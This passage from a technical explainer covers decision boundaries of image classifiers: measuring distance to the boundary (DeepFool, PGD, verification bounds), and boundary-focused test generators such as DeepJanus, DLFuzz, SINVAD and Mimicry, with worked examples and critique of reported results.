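These lengths are straight-line distances, called ℓ2. Many studies instead use the largest change to any single pixel, called ℓ∞. The divisor is then the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so the example gives 0.8 ÷ 5.6 ≈ 0.14. A reported distance therefore means little unless the report also states which measure it uses.

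The formula works best on class scores. For two classes, the difference between their softmax probabilities is tanh(m/2), and putting that difference into the formula gives sinh(m) ÷ ‖∇m(x)‖. At a margin of 0.8, using probabilities raises the estimated distance only from 0.20 to 0.22. At a margin of 10, it makes the estimate about 1,100 times too large, even for a linear classifier, because the probabilities hardly change there.

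Very small gradients can also make the boundary hard to locate. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) describes networks trained well past the point of lowest test loss. At inputs far from the boundary, the gradient of the loss was often so small that the computer returned zero, so it could not be used to estimate the boundary's distance or direction.

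### DeepFool and the rival classes

Deep networks are not linear, so one step rarely lands on the boundary. Suppose the margin is 0.8 − 4t + 4t² after moving a distance t against the gradient. The first-order distance is 0.2, but the margin there is still 0.16. The slope at that point is −2.4, so the next step is 0.16 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 0.067, for a total of 0.267. A third step brings the total to 0.2762, close to the actual boundary at 0.2764.

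In one dimension, this is Newton's method for finding a zero. DeepFool, the attack algorithm that Mickisch and colleagues used, does the same for all the pixels at once. It recomputes the gradients after each step, stops when the predicted label changes, and returns the sum of the steps. If every step fell slightly short of the boundary, as in the example, the label would never change, so implementations lengthen the steps a little.

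Each DeepFool step is the shortest route to the boundary of a linear approximation of the classifier, but the sum of the steps may not be the shortest route to the real boundary. DeepFool also does not search for a closer crossing after it finds one.

At every step, the algorithm has to compare the distances to the rival classes, because the class with the second-highest score may not be the nearest.

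| Rival | Margin of "5" over the rival | Norm of the gradient | First-order distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6" | 0.8 | 4 | 0.20 |
| "3" | 1.5 | 10 | 0.15 |

The runner-up is "6", but the boundary with "3" is closer because the margin over "3" shrinks faster as the input changes. Checking all nine other classes takes little compute, but a classifier with a thousand classes requires 999 gradients per step, so testers often check only the highest-scoring classes and accept that they may miss a closer boundary.

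A tester who wants the boundary between 5 and 6 can instead use "6" as the only rival. When the two classes tie, the tester still has to check that no third class scores higher, because if one does, the point isn't on the learned boundary.

### Estimating the direction from labels

A tester without access to gradients can estimate the direction by making many queries. The tester first finds a point on the boundary by bisection, then adds small random changes to that point and gets a label for each result. If the boundary is nearly flat there, the label, "5" or "6", shows which side of the boundary each change points to.

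The tester reverses the changes in the second group, then averages all the changes. Their components along the boundary tend to cancel, while their components across it add up, so the average is roughly perpendicular to the boundary. The tester returns to the original image, follows this direction until the label changes, bisects to find the crossing, and repeats the procedure from the new point.

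*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) gives the relation that determines how much a poor direction costs. If the boundary is flat and its shortest distance from the image is R, the distance along another direction is

r = R ÷ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between that direction and the shortest route. For an image of 784 pixels and a flat boundary, the averaging method gives approximately these results:

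| Random changes tried | Cosine of the angle | Distance found, relative to the shortest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 1.06 |

A random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√784, or 1/28, with the best direction, so the boundary is about 28 times as far away in the random direction. This helps explain why random noise seldom changes a prediction. It also shows why gradients are useful, since one backward pass through the network gives a direction that would otherwise take thousands of labels to estimate.

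### Upper and lower bounds

Every crossing a search finds gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. If the crossing is at a distance of 0.3, the nearest point of the boundary is at most 0.3 away, and it may be closer in a direction the search did not try. The first-order distance alone gives neither an upper nor a lower bound. It was too short in the example above, and it would have been too long if the margin had fallen faster after the first step.

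A failed search does not prove that the boundary lies outside the search radius. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) gives an example using projected gradient descent (PGD), a common search that takes repeated gradient steps within a fixed radius. An image of an 8 kept its label after 200 steps and 10 random restarts, but PGD had missed the worst change within that radius. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compared PGD with an exact solver and found that PGD missed label changes for a larger share of images as the radius grew.

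To get a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, the tester has to prove that no crossing exists within some radius. Formal verification does this by calculating how low the margin could fall for any change up to that size. If the result is positive, the boundary lies outside that radius. The tester can bisect again, this time over the radius, to find the largest one for which the proof succeeds.

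A small example shows why the bound tends to be lower than the true distance. Suppose a network with one input x computes two intermediate values, a = x and b = x, and its margin is 0.8 − 5a + 3b. The margin equals 0.8 − 2x, so the boundary is 0.4 from x = 0. For inputs within r of 0, a simple verifier uses only the fact that a and b each lie between −r and r, not that they are equal. The lowest margin it computes is 0.8 − 5r − 3r, which is positive only for r below 0.1. It therefore proves only that the boundary is at least 0.1 away, a quarter of the true distance.

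Verifiers can track more of these connections, but doing so takes more computation. The exact problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows manageably with network size. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that verifiers either approximate the bounds or use more computation to achieve completeness.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) measured the gap between the lower bounds and the upper bounds from PGD on ten images of digits. The upper bounds were 1.5 to 5 times the lower bounds for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. The ratio was below 1.5 only for networks trained using a bound on the worst-case loss.

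Verifiers' bounds become looser as the permitted change grows. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) introduces a tighter verifier but notes that all methods of its kind become loose at sufficiently large ℓ2 distances. In *E-Globe* (2026), several fast verifiers' bounds on the margin became substantially looser when the permitted change per pixel rose from 0.01 to 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1. This is a particular problem for boundary tests, because closing the gap in a 5 turns white pixels black, and proving a result for every change of that size is infeasible for most networks.

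An upper bound on the distance to the boundary can be useful without being tight. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) points out that a search that always overestimated the distance by 10% would be as good as an exact one for many purposes, because the tester could correct for the error. But checking whether a search is that consistent requires exact distances, and the study had to use small networks, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, to compute them.

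### How far the methods disagree

In 2020, Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool's upper bounds on distance and reported that the learned boundary moves closer to images during training. After each pass through the training data, they measured distances for 1,000 random training images and 1,000 random test images. If DeepFool found no crossing, they added random noise to the image and tried again. Distances did not differ significantly between training and test images. Misclassified images were on average much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones.

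They considered whether overfitting or a lack of capacity explained the falling distances. Test error was improving, which counts against overfitting, and adversarial training succeeded with the same network designs, which counts against a lack of capacity. They published graphs only for digits and clothing and left the photograph results for a later version. They proposed checking DeepFool's distances with other attacks or formal verification.

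Later comparisons are a reason to run that check. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attack algorithms, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. The reference for each image was the shortest distance that any implementation found. An implementation scores 100 if it matches the reference on every image and 0 if it finds nothing within the range tested.

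For ℓ2 distances on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the best algorithm (DDN) scored 92.9. DeepFool scored 40.6 in one software library and 32.3 in another. Suppose the shortest known distances average 0.3, the longest of them is 1, and any distance above 1 counts as 1. A score of 92.9 then corresponds to an average distance of about 0.35, and a score of 40.6 to about 0.72. DeepFool was faster, needing about a quarter as many forward passes as DDN.

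The decline that Mickisch and colleagues saw would still be real if DeepFool overestimated the distance to the boundary by the same factor throughout training, but the size of the decline would be uncertain if that factor changed.

An attack's implementation can affect its results as much as the choice of algorithm. APGD, an attack that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9 for one distance measure in its original version and about 26 in another library. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to a setting that made the second version start from five random points instead of one, so it used up the permitted passes before trying smaller changes. A report of boundary distances should therefore name the library and settings as well as the algorithm.

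Stronger methods agree more closely. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (*Adversarial Frontiers*, 2026) combined several minimum-distance algorithms and kept the smallest distance found for each image. They compared the combination with AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, on 13 networks that they had not used to choose the combination. At the usual ℓ2 distance, on average 1.5 percentage points fewer images kept their correct label under the combination than under AutoAttack. The difference was largest on a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, where 20.3% of images kept their label under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination. For ℓ∞, AutoAttack did better by 0.2 points on average.

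Close agreement doesn't show that the distances are near the true minimum. All the algorithms in the combination follow gradients, so they can all fail on a network whose gradients are misleading, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge. They also suggest rejecting a new network early if its curve of surviving images after 4,000 passes per image is already below an older network's curve after 12,000. This saves computation, but both curves are based on upper bounds on the distances. Proving that the new network's boundary is closer would require a lower bound for the older network.

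### Why the nearest crossing is usually a poor boundary test

Even a perfect measurement of the shortest distance to the boundary would usually not show where noticeable changes to the input cross it. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched outward from 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they found the nearest crossing, then the nearest in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The changes needed to cross the boundary became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth direction in the normally trained network, compared with about the twentieth in an adversarially trained one.

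For the normally trained network, a change of length 0.5 along any of the first ten directions reduced accuracy to zero. This is a small change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a change of that length, spread evenly, would alter each value by about 2.3 levels out of 255. A picture of a cat would still clearly show a cat, so the search has tested robustness.

A simple model shows that the more robust of two classifiers can have the more displaced boundary. Let s be the number of steps taken so far toward closing the gap in a 5, and let n be the strength of a pattern too faint for people to see, with both in the same units of pixel distance. The reference boundary is at s = 11.5, between images 11 and 12, and the pattern should not affect the label.

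| Classifier | Margin of "5" over "6" | Nearest crossing from s = 0, n = 0 | Crossing on the path, n = 0 | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.5 − s + 50n | 11.5 ÷ √2501 ≈ 0.23 | 11.5 | 0 |
| B | 8.5 − s + 5n | 8.5 ÷ √26 ≈ 1.67 | 8.5 | −3 |

Classifier A switches from 5 to 6 exactly where people do, but even a trace of the faint pattern changes its answer. Classifier B is far less sensitive to the pattern, but it switches from 5 to 6 three steps too early. A tester who ranked the two by distance to the nearest boundary crossing would prefer B.

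The boundary's shape may also differ between the two kinds of crossing. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary was less curved between two test images than between a test image and an adversarial one. The tester also cannot predict which class lies on the other side. In Paiton and colleagues' adversarially trained network, the classes near an image were more varied for eight of the ten classes, and corresponded less to similarity in meaning.

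The nearest crossing is more informative when a rule gives the correct class of every possible input, as for points on two concentric spheres. For images, the tester has to restrict the search to changes that matter. The tester can still use the gradient to calculate how fast the margin falls along the chosen path instead of in the steepest direction. If the margin of "5" is 0.8 at image 7 and falls by 0.5 per step, the first-order estimate of the crossing is 1.6 steps later, at 8.6. The tester can then use the predictions for images 8 and 9 to confirm or correct this estimate.

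This only works if the tester has a path along which a 5 really becomes a 6. A straight blend of two photographs seldom provides such a path, because the halfway image shows both objects faintly superimposed. The tester can use evolutionary search to look for suitable changes to a description of the input, such as the strokes of a digit, or interpolate in a generative model's latent space, which can produce intermediate images that look more natural than a blend.

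## Spreading tests along the boundary with evolutionary search

A search that starts from a single input finds one crossing of the learned boundary. If a digit classifier switches from "5" to "6" too early on a wide, upright 5, the tester still doesn't know how the classifier treats narrow or slanted 5s. In 2020, Riccio and Tonella introduced DeepJanus, a test generator (a program that creates inputs for testing a classifier) that collects boundary pairs from many parts of the boundary. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes small random changes to a population of candidate tests and keeps the best ones.

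They call the result the frontier of behaviours, a set of pairs of similar inputs where the system behaves correctly on one input and misbehaves on the other. A tester then checks whether the frontier lies inside the validity domain. A classifier passes if it gets a 5 wrong only after the 5 has become unrecognisable or indistinguishable from a 6. If people can still read the misclassified image as a 5, the pair has exposed a fault. The motivation came from ISO/PAS 21448, a safety standard for assisted and autonomous driving under which developers must identify unsafe situations and show that they are sufficiently implausible.

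### Describing digits and roads by control points

DeepJanus changes a description of the input instead of its pixels. For a handwritten digit, a program called Potrace converts the image into an outline made of Bézier curves. Each cubic segment has a start point P₀, an end point P₁ and two control points C₁ and C₂:

B(t) = (1 − t)³P₀ + 3(1 − t)²t C₁ + 3(1 − t)t² C₂ + t³P₁, with t running from 0 to 1.

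The curve runs from P₀ to P₁, and the control points pull it sideways. Moving C₁ shifts any point on the curve by at most 4/9 of the distance C₁ moves, and the shift shrinks to zero at both ends. A small random change therefore bends the stroke smoothly, as a different writer might, whereas random changes to the pixels would only add speckles. After each change, DeepJanus redraws the outline as a 28 by 28 pixel image, because the classifier accepts only images of that size.

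Riccio and Tonella's second test system was a self-driving car in a simulator. Its input description is a list of control points for the centre line of a road, joined by a smooth curve. The starting roads have ten points, spaced 25 metres apart. DeepJanus rejects any road that crosses itself, leaves a fixed square or ends where it began. Only the road's shape varies. Every road has two lanes with grass on both sides, and the weather is always clear.

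### Scoring a pair

Each candidate in the population is a pair of inputs. DeepJanus starts from a seed, which is an input that the system already handles correctly, makes two copies and changes one of them slightly. Two fitness functions then score the pair. One measures whether the pair has reached the boundary. For a pair x with members m₁ and m₂, it is

f₂(x) = eval(m₁) × eval(m₂) if the product is positive, and −1 otherwise.

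Lower values are better. For digits, eval is the softmax output for the seed's class minus the highest output for any other class, which is the margin on the probability scale. The table tracks one pair, using invented margins for "5".

| Stage | Margin of m₁ | Margin of m₂ | Product | f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both close to the seed | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| m₂ changes | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
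| m₁ changes | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| m₂ crosses the boundary | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.03 | −1 |
| m₁ crosses too | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Until the pair straddles the boundary, the product improves when either member moves closer to it. Once m₂ crosses, the score drops to −1, the best possible value. If m₁ also crosses, the product becomes positive again, so the search favors pairs with one member on each side.

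A pair with margins of 0.9 and −0.9 would also score −1, although its members may be far apart. The other fitness function therefore takes account of the distance between them:

f₁(x) = spars(x, A) − k × dist(m₁, m₂).

Higher values are better. A is the archive of boundary pairs found so far, and spars(x, A) is the distance from x to the nearest pair in A. For digits, dist is the Euclidean distance between the two images' pixel values. For roads, it is a weighted edit distance, which measures how much one sequence of points and angles must change to become the other. To compare two pairs, DeepJanus matches up their members in both possible ways, averages the two distances for each matching and takes the smaller average.

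The constant k sets how much a pair's width lowers its score. Riccio and Tonella used 0.1 for digits and 0.01 for roads, so width had little influence. Suppose one pair of digits has a width of 1 and is 6 away from the archive, while another has a width of 5 and is 6.5 away. The wider pair scores higher, at 6.0 compared with 5.9.

### The archive, mutation and repopulation

Evolutionary algorithms tend to converge on one region of the input space. DeepJanus covered only a tiny part of the frontier in preliminary runs without its sparseness term. This term comes from novelty search, which rewards a candidate for differing from what the search has already found. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) uses novelty as the sole objective, comparing new robot behaviours with a growing buffer of old ones. DeepJanus has to combine novelty with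 closeness to the boundary, because most novel inputs are far from it.

Only pairs that straddle the boundary can enter the archive. If a new pair is further from its nearest neighbour in the archive than a threshold, DeepJanus adds it. Otherwise, it keeps only the pair whose members are closer together. This narrows the pairs over time, but a wide pair with no near neighbour can remain until the search finds a narrower one nearby. A tester can narrow such a pair afterwards by bisecting the path that moves each control point from its position in one member to its position in the other. This is possible because both members descend from the same seed, so their control points correspond.

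One round, or generation, goes as follows:

1. DeepJanus picks parents by comparing candidates two at a time. A pair wins if it is at least as good on both fitness functions and better on one. If neither pair wins this way, the algorithm (NSGA-II, a standard method for several objectives) prefers the one in the less crowded region.
2. Mutation moves one randomly chosen point in one member of each selected pair. If the new input breaks a constraint, or is identical to its parent or to the other member once drawn, DeepJanus tries again.
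3. Repopulation replaces a few of the worst pairs with new ones, preferably from seeds that have not yet produced anything in the archive.
4. The system under test runs on the new inputs, DeepJanus updates the archive, and the best of the old and new pairs survive.

For digits, Riccio and Tonella used 100 pairs and 4,000 generations, or about 400,000 new images per run. Driving simulations take minutes, so for roads they used 12 pairs and 100 generations.

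### Can people still read the misclassified digits?

Riccio and Tonella trained one network design twice on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The network classified 99.11% of test images correctly when trained with the default learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each training step, and 84.34% when trained with a rate a thousand times lower. They ran DeepJanus on each network once per digit class and selected 90 misclassified images from each frontier, including some close to an ordinary printed digit and some far from it.

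Twenty crowdworkers each viewed nine of these images, plus an easy one to check their attention. For each image, they chose a digit from 0 to 9 and rated their confidence from −2 (not at all confident) to 2 (very confident).

| Classifier's accuracy | Read as the seed's digit | Read as another digit | Mean confidence when read as the seed's digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.11% | 69 of 90 | 21 of 90 | 0.46 |
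| 84.34% | 82 of 90 | 8 of 90 | 1.52 |

The difference is in the expected direction and is probably not due to chance (p = 0.014), but its size is uncertain. The shares are 77% and 91%, and a standard 95% interval for the gap runs from about 4 to 25 percentage points. This interval is somewhat too narrow because it treats answers from the same person as independent. Each image also had only one reader, so a careless answer can't be distinguished from an ambiguous digit.

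The better classifier failed Riccio and Tonella's test. People could read 69 of its 90 misclassified images as the original digit, so on this evidence most of its frontier lies inside the validity domain. Riccio and Tonella argue that these images were hard for people too, and the mean confidence of 0.46, between "borderline" and "quite confident", partly supports this. Either answer may well be acceptable for some of the images, but identifying them requires several readers per image.

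The other 21 images are harder to interpret. Riccio and Tonella count all of them as invalid, but the readers had no way to answer "not a digit", so a scribble and a clear 6 would both appear in this group. No answer to the scribble is wrong, because it is outside the validity domain. If the classifier called the 6 a "6", it correctly labelled a valid input, but DeepJanus would still record a misclassification because its eval function always compares the output with the seed's label.

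The 77% figure is also not an estimate of how often the classifier fails in use. DeepJanus searched for failures and then discarded those that resembled each other, so a common way of writing a 5 can count as much in the archive as a rare one.

### The lane-keeping test

The self-driving car's network outputs a steering angle rather than a class, so Riccio and Tonella used a pass/fail result, where the car passes on a road if it stays in its lane. They defined eval as half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the middle of the lane during the drive. This value is positive if the car stays in the lane and negative if it leaves, so f₂ works as it does for digits.

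They again compared a well-trained network, which learned from recordings of an autopilot on 30 varied roads, with a badly trained one, which learned from a single road shaped like a sine wave. Instead of using human readers to judge validity, they used the highway standard's minimum curve radius of 47 feet and counted a frontier road with a tighter curve as invalid.

| Training roads | Frontier roads that met the standard | Frontier roads that broke it | Mean tightest radius of those that broke it |
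|---|---|---|---|
| 30 varied roads | 1 | 141 | 37.4 feet |
| One sine wave | 56 | 173 | 40.4 feet |

This result is much clearer than the one for digits. Only one of the well-trained car's frontier roads (fewer than 1%) met the standard, and it barely cleared the limit, whereas 24% of the other car's roads met it. The same rule also applies to every road, so careless readers are not a concern.

However, the rule checks only curvature. The badly trained car learned on a sine-wave road, y = 10 sin(x/10) in metres, whose tightest bends have a radius of 10 metres. That is about 33 feet, well below the standard's 47-foot minimum. The car still left its lane on 56 roads with gentler bends, apparently because it lacked practice with varied bends.

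The standard is also written for people who build roads. A car may have to drive on an old road that doesn't meet the standard, and leaving the lane there is just as dangerous. A tester who adopts the 47-foot limit should therefore confirm that the car will only be used on roads that comply with it.

### Comparing frontiers by their radius

Riccio and Tonella also wanted a number that would rank two systems without human readers. They chose the frontier radius, the average distance of the frontier inputs from a reference input Ω:

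radius(S) = (sum of dist(m, Ω) over all m in S) ÷ (number of inputs in S).

For digits, Ω was the same digit in a font that resembles handwriting, and for roads it was a straight road. The inner radius uses the member of each pair that the system handles correctly, and the outer radius uses the other member. A larger radius should mean the system tolerates larger changes. The experiments used ten runs of DeepJanus on each system, with fives as the seeds for the digit classifiers.

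For comparison, they ran DLFuzz from the same seeds. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, describe a test generator that changes pixels along a gradient. It tries to increase

(sum of the outputs for the strongest rival classes) − (output for the original class) + λ × (sum of the outputs of selected neurons).

The first two terms push the image across the learned boundary. The last term, weighted by λ, raises the outputs of a few chosen neurons, by default ones that earlier tests activated often. It is meant to make the tests activate more neurons overall, on the theory that this exercises more of the network's logic. DLFuzz has no term that keeps the images it generates different from one another. It also changes one image at a time, so Riccio and Tonella could not use it for the car, which has to be tested on a continuous drive.

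| Test | Better system | Worse system | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, DeepJanus, inner radius | 10.575 | 10.284 | 0.0003 |
| Digits, DeepJanus, outer radius | 10.597 | 10.328 | 0.0006 |
| Digits, DLFuzz, outer radius | 9.889 | 9.976 | 0.385 |
| Roads, DeepJanus, inner radius | 55.968 | 52.853 | 0.018 |
| Roads, DeepJanus, outer radius | 57.236 | 55.565 | 0.093 |

Unlike DLFuzz, DeepJanus separated the two digit classifiers. For the cars, Riccio and Tonella describe the difference in radius as significant, but the p-value for the outer radius is above their threshold of 0.05.

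The digits' outer radii differ by only 2.6%, but Riccio and Tonella report a large effect size of 1.87. This effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation, here 0.269 divided by about 0.144. It is large because repeated runs gave almost the same radius, so it shows that the difference is consistent, not that it is big. The ten runs also tested the same two trained networks, so they are good evidence that these two differ but weak evidence that more accurate classifiers have larger frontiers in general.

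On the other hand, the difference in tolerance may be larger than the 2.6% difference in radius, because most of the radius is the distance between a handwritten 5 and a printed one. DLFuzz's images stay fairly close to their seeds, which suggests that the seeds were nearly 10 units from the reference. Suppose a seed is 10 units from the reference and the search moves it 3 units at right angles to the line between them, as is typical of unrelated directions among 784 pixels. By Pythagoras, the new image is √109 ≈ 10.44 units from the reference. If the classifier tolerates a change of 4 units instead, the distance is √116 ≈ 10.77. The tolerated change is a third larger, but the radius grows by only 3%. Measuring each frontier image's distance from its own seed would test tolerance more directly.

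The result might also be due to differences in the seeds, since each classifier's seeds had to be images that it classified correctly. The weaker classifier probably fails on unusual fives, so its seeds could have been more ordinary and closer to the printed 5. The DLFuzz results are evidence against this, because DLFuzz started from the same seeds and the weaker classifier's radius was, if anything, slightly larger.

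DeepJanus's larger radii don't support Riccio and Tonella's conclusion that it explores the frontier more thoroughly than DLFuzz, because a hundred nearly identical images far from the reference would also have a large radius. The better argument is that only DeepJanus is designed to reward differences between its outputs. The two tools also test different things. DLFuzz tests robustness, and when Guo and colleagues looked at all 366 images it had generated in their own experiments, they found none whose digit or object had changed. Its failure to rank the classifiers by radius doesn't make it a poor robustness test.

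Human judgments are better evidence than the radius that the weaker systems fail on easier inputs. Crowdworkers saw one frontier image from each digit classifier and chose the one that was easier to recognise, with two people judging each pair. Both chose the weaker classifier's image in 77 cases and the better classifier's in 4, and they disagreed in 19. For roads, the counts were 79, 9 and 12. The design had only 90 comparisons per system, so the totals of 100 may include the ten attention checks, but removing those would not change the conclusion.

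### Choices that shape the frontier

The radius depends on the reference image. If the printed 5 leans right, frontier images that lean the same way count as closer, whether or not they are easier to read. Riccio and Tonella tried other references for both digits and roads and reached the same conclusions.

DeepJanus uses distance measures from earlier studies, without tuning them. Pixel distance is a doubtful measure of how different two digits are. Closing the gap in a 5 might turn six black pixels white, a distance of √6 ≈ 2.4 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Shifting a 20-pixel-tall vertical stroke sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels, a distance of √40 ≈ 6.3. The archive threshold for digits was 4, so DeepJanus would treat the shifted stroke as a new part of the frontier and the closed gap as a near-duplicate, even though only closing the gap makes a different digit.

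The threshold also affects the radius. Suppose a search finds 90 similar boundary pairs at a distance of 10 from the reference and 10 scattered ones at a distance of 12. A low threshold keeps them all, and the radius is 10.2. A higher threshold might keep only 5 of the similar pairs and all the scattered ones, which gives a radius of 11.3 for the same classifier. The share of readable images can change in the same way.

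Riccio and Tonella advise testers to measure the smallest distance between inputs in a random, diverse set, set the threshold above it at first, and then adjust the threshold until the archive has a useful size. They chose their own thresholds, 4 for digits and 35 for roads, in a few preliminary runs and report no results for other values. Their comparisons between the two versions of each system are fair because both versions had the same threshold, but it would be unfair to compare radii from studies with different thresholds.

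### What became of the approach

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, replaced the archive with a map. It kept the descriptions of digits and roads but sorted the results by features people can name, such as how bold a digit is and how broken its line is. Each cell of the map holds the worst failure, or nearest miss, found for one combination of features. This avoids some of the problems with pixel distance and lets a developer quickly see, for example, that thin, broken digits cause failures.

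In one-hour runs on a digit classifier, DeepJanus found 43 misclassified images on average, DLFuzz 111, and DeepHyperion between 1,163 and 7,292, depending on the features. These totals exaggerate the difference, because DeepJanus discards near-duplicates by design. DeepHyperion still did better when Zohdinasab and colleagues counted only map cells that contained a failure, though that measure favours DeepHyperion, which was built to fill the map. Its drawback for boundary testing is that it keeps single inputs and selects those with the most negative margin, so it moves past the learned boundary without recording where it crossed.

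*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive and repopulation in much the same way, but to find failures rather than boundary pairs. Its search rewards a failing request for being unlike earlier failures and regularly replaces requests that don't fail. In more than a million tests, the versions that rewarded diversity found fewer failures than a search for failures alone, but more kinds of failure.

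All these tools need a hand-designed description of the input. The description must be easy to vary and must still produce realistic inputs after random changes, and a program must be able to convert it into an input the system accepts. Engineers who work on systems such as cars and aircraft often have such descriptions already. For the language-model applications, Sorokin and colleagues had to list features such as the type of venue a driver asks for, the politeness of the request and its spelling mistakes.

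The description also limits which parts of the boundary the search can reach. DeepJanus varies the shape of a road but not the weather, so it cannot find failures caused by fog. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) applied the digit model to colour photographs of house numbers. The model reduced the photographs to black-and-white shapes, and few of the readable results kept their original label. They found no effective model for ImageNet, which has a thousand kinds of object.

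A photograph of a cat has no short list of control points that could be adjusted to turn it step by step into a dog. A generative model can learn a substitute for them from examples. Mimicry, a tool that takes this approach, has outperformed DeepJanus at boundary testing, according to *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026).

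## Searching for boundary inputs with generative models

A generative model is a network that learns from examples to produce new data of the same kind. It builds an image from a list of numbers called a latent vector, and a small change to those numbers usually gives a plausible variation on the image. Testers can vary the latent vector as DeepJanus varies its control points, but nobody has to design the latent vector.

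Researchers have built test generators on three kinds of generative model.

| Kind | How it makes an image | What it offers a tester |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | An encoder compresses an existing image into a latent vector, and a decoder turns the vector back into an image | A fast search that can start from any image, but often blurred results on complex photographs |
| StyleGAN | A network turns random numbers into a latent vector with a separate part for each layer of the image generator | Separate control over shape, texture and colour |
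| Diffusion model | The model starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps | Detailed, realistic images, but slow generation |

All three learn from data, usually the same data as the classifier under test. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, point out that a generator will rarely produce inputs that are rare in its training data. For example, few people write a 5 whose gap is nearly closed, so the training data contain few of the images that a boundary test needs.

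### The nearest change of label in latent space

Kang and colleagues built SINVAD, which searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder. For handwritten digits, their encoder turns the 784 pixels of an image into a latent vector of 400 numbers. Averaging the latent vectors of two digits and decoding the result produces an image that looks much more like a single digit with an intermediate shape than an average of their pixels does.

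SINVAD starts from a test image i₀ and looks for an image i that minimises

f(i) = |E(i) − E(i₀)| if the predicted class has changed, and ∞ if it has not.

A genetic algorithm adds noise to copies of the seed's latent vector and combines the best ones. It also resets randomly chosen numbers in the copies to their original values, which speeds up the search.

The formula leads the search to a tie between classes, even though it has no term for one. If an image with a changed label were well past the learned boundary, a slightly smaller change would keep the new label and score better. SINVAD therefore approaches the boundary from the far side. This is again a search for the nearest crossing, but in latent space, where it is harder to change a prediction with a pattern too faint to see.

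To check that the results were near the boundary, Kang and colleagues measured the average gap between the two highest probabilities. They used 10,000 SINVAD images each for digits and clothing, and 200 for a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

| Images | SINVAD's images | Ordinary test images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.064 | 0.996 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.133 | 0.919 |
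| ImageNet-32 | 0.042 | 0.195 |

Ordinary test images are an easy baseline to beat because most of them are far from any boundary. The ImageNet row is the least informative because, with 1,000 classes, the classifier was so unsure that even ordinary photographs had a gap of only 0.195. So a small gap there may be between two classes that both have low probability.

About 300 people per dataset also rated images of digits and handwritten letters, scoring how much each image resembled each class on a scale from 1 to 5. For each of 100 seeds per dataset, the ratings compared SINVAD's image with the original and with the results of two pixel attacks aimed at the same pair of classes. SINVAD's image had the most evenly balanced ratings of the four in 55% of comparisons for digits and 58% for letters, against 25% by chance. The effect was small to medium, but it supports the idea that if an image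 found by searching latent space is ambiguous to the classifier, it is more likely to be ambiguous to people too.

The search can be restricted to one class t by making f infinite unless the prediction is t. Kang and colleagues ran this version 1,000 times for each pair of digits and used the success rate to identify pairs that a network confuses. To test this, they trained networks on data with some labels deliberately mixed up, for example between 0 and 1. With up to 10% of the labels mixed, the correlation with the amount of mixing was 0.88 for the success rate and 0.53 for the error rate on the test set. This fits the earlier calculation that accuracy hardly changes when the boundary moves slightly, although the success rate doesn't measure how far the boundary has moved.

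The autoencoder itself can cause failures. A simple check is to pass ordinary test images through the encoder and decoder, without any search, and see if the classifier still recognises them. In a test with ten ImageNet classes, accuracy was 67.4% on the original images, 59.5% after reconstruction by a large autoencoder and 32.6% after reconstruction by a simple one. For digits, some autoencoders with very small latent vectors turned an unusual 7 into a 3, a 4 or a 9.

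### Mimicry step by step

Weißl and colleagues distinguish targeted searches, which look for the boundary between the starting class and a particular rival, from untargeted ones, which accept any rival. They describe SINVAD as untargeted, which is true of its main formula but not of the version that aims at class t. Their own tool, Mimicry, is targeted and uses a StyleGAN:

1. The tester names a starting class, say "5". The StyleGAN generates an image of that class from a random latent vector w₀. If the classifier doesn't predict "5", Mimicry draws another image.
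2. Mimicry takes the class with the second-highest probability, say "6", as the target and generates an example of it from a latent vector w_g.
3. It mixes the two vectors into w′ = κw₀ + (1 − κ)w_g, where κ contains a separate weight for each layer.
4. The StyleGAN turns w′ into an image, and the classifier returns its probabilities.
5. An evolutionary optimiser keeps the weights that score best on two objectives, closeness to a tie and novelty, then varies them and returns to step 3 until the budget runs out.

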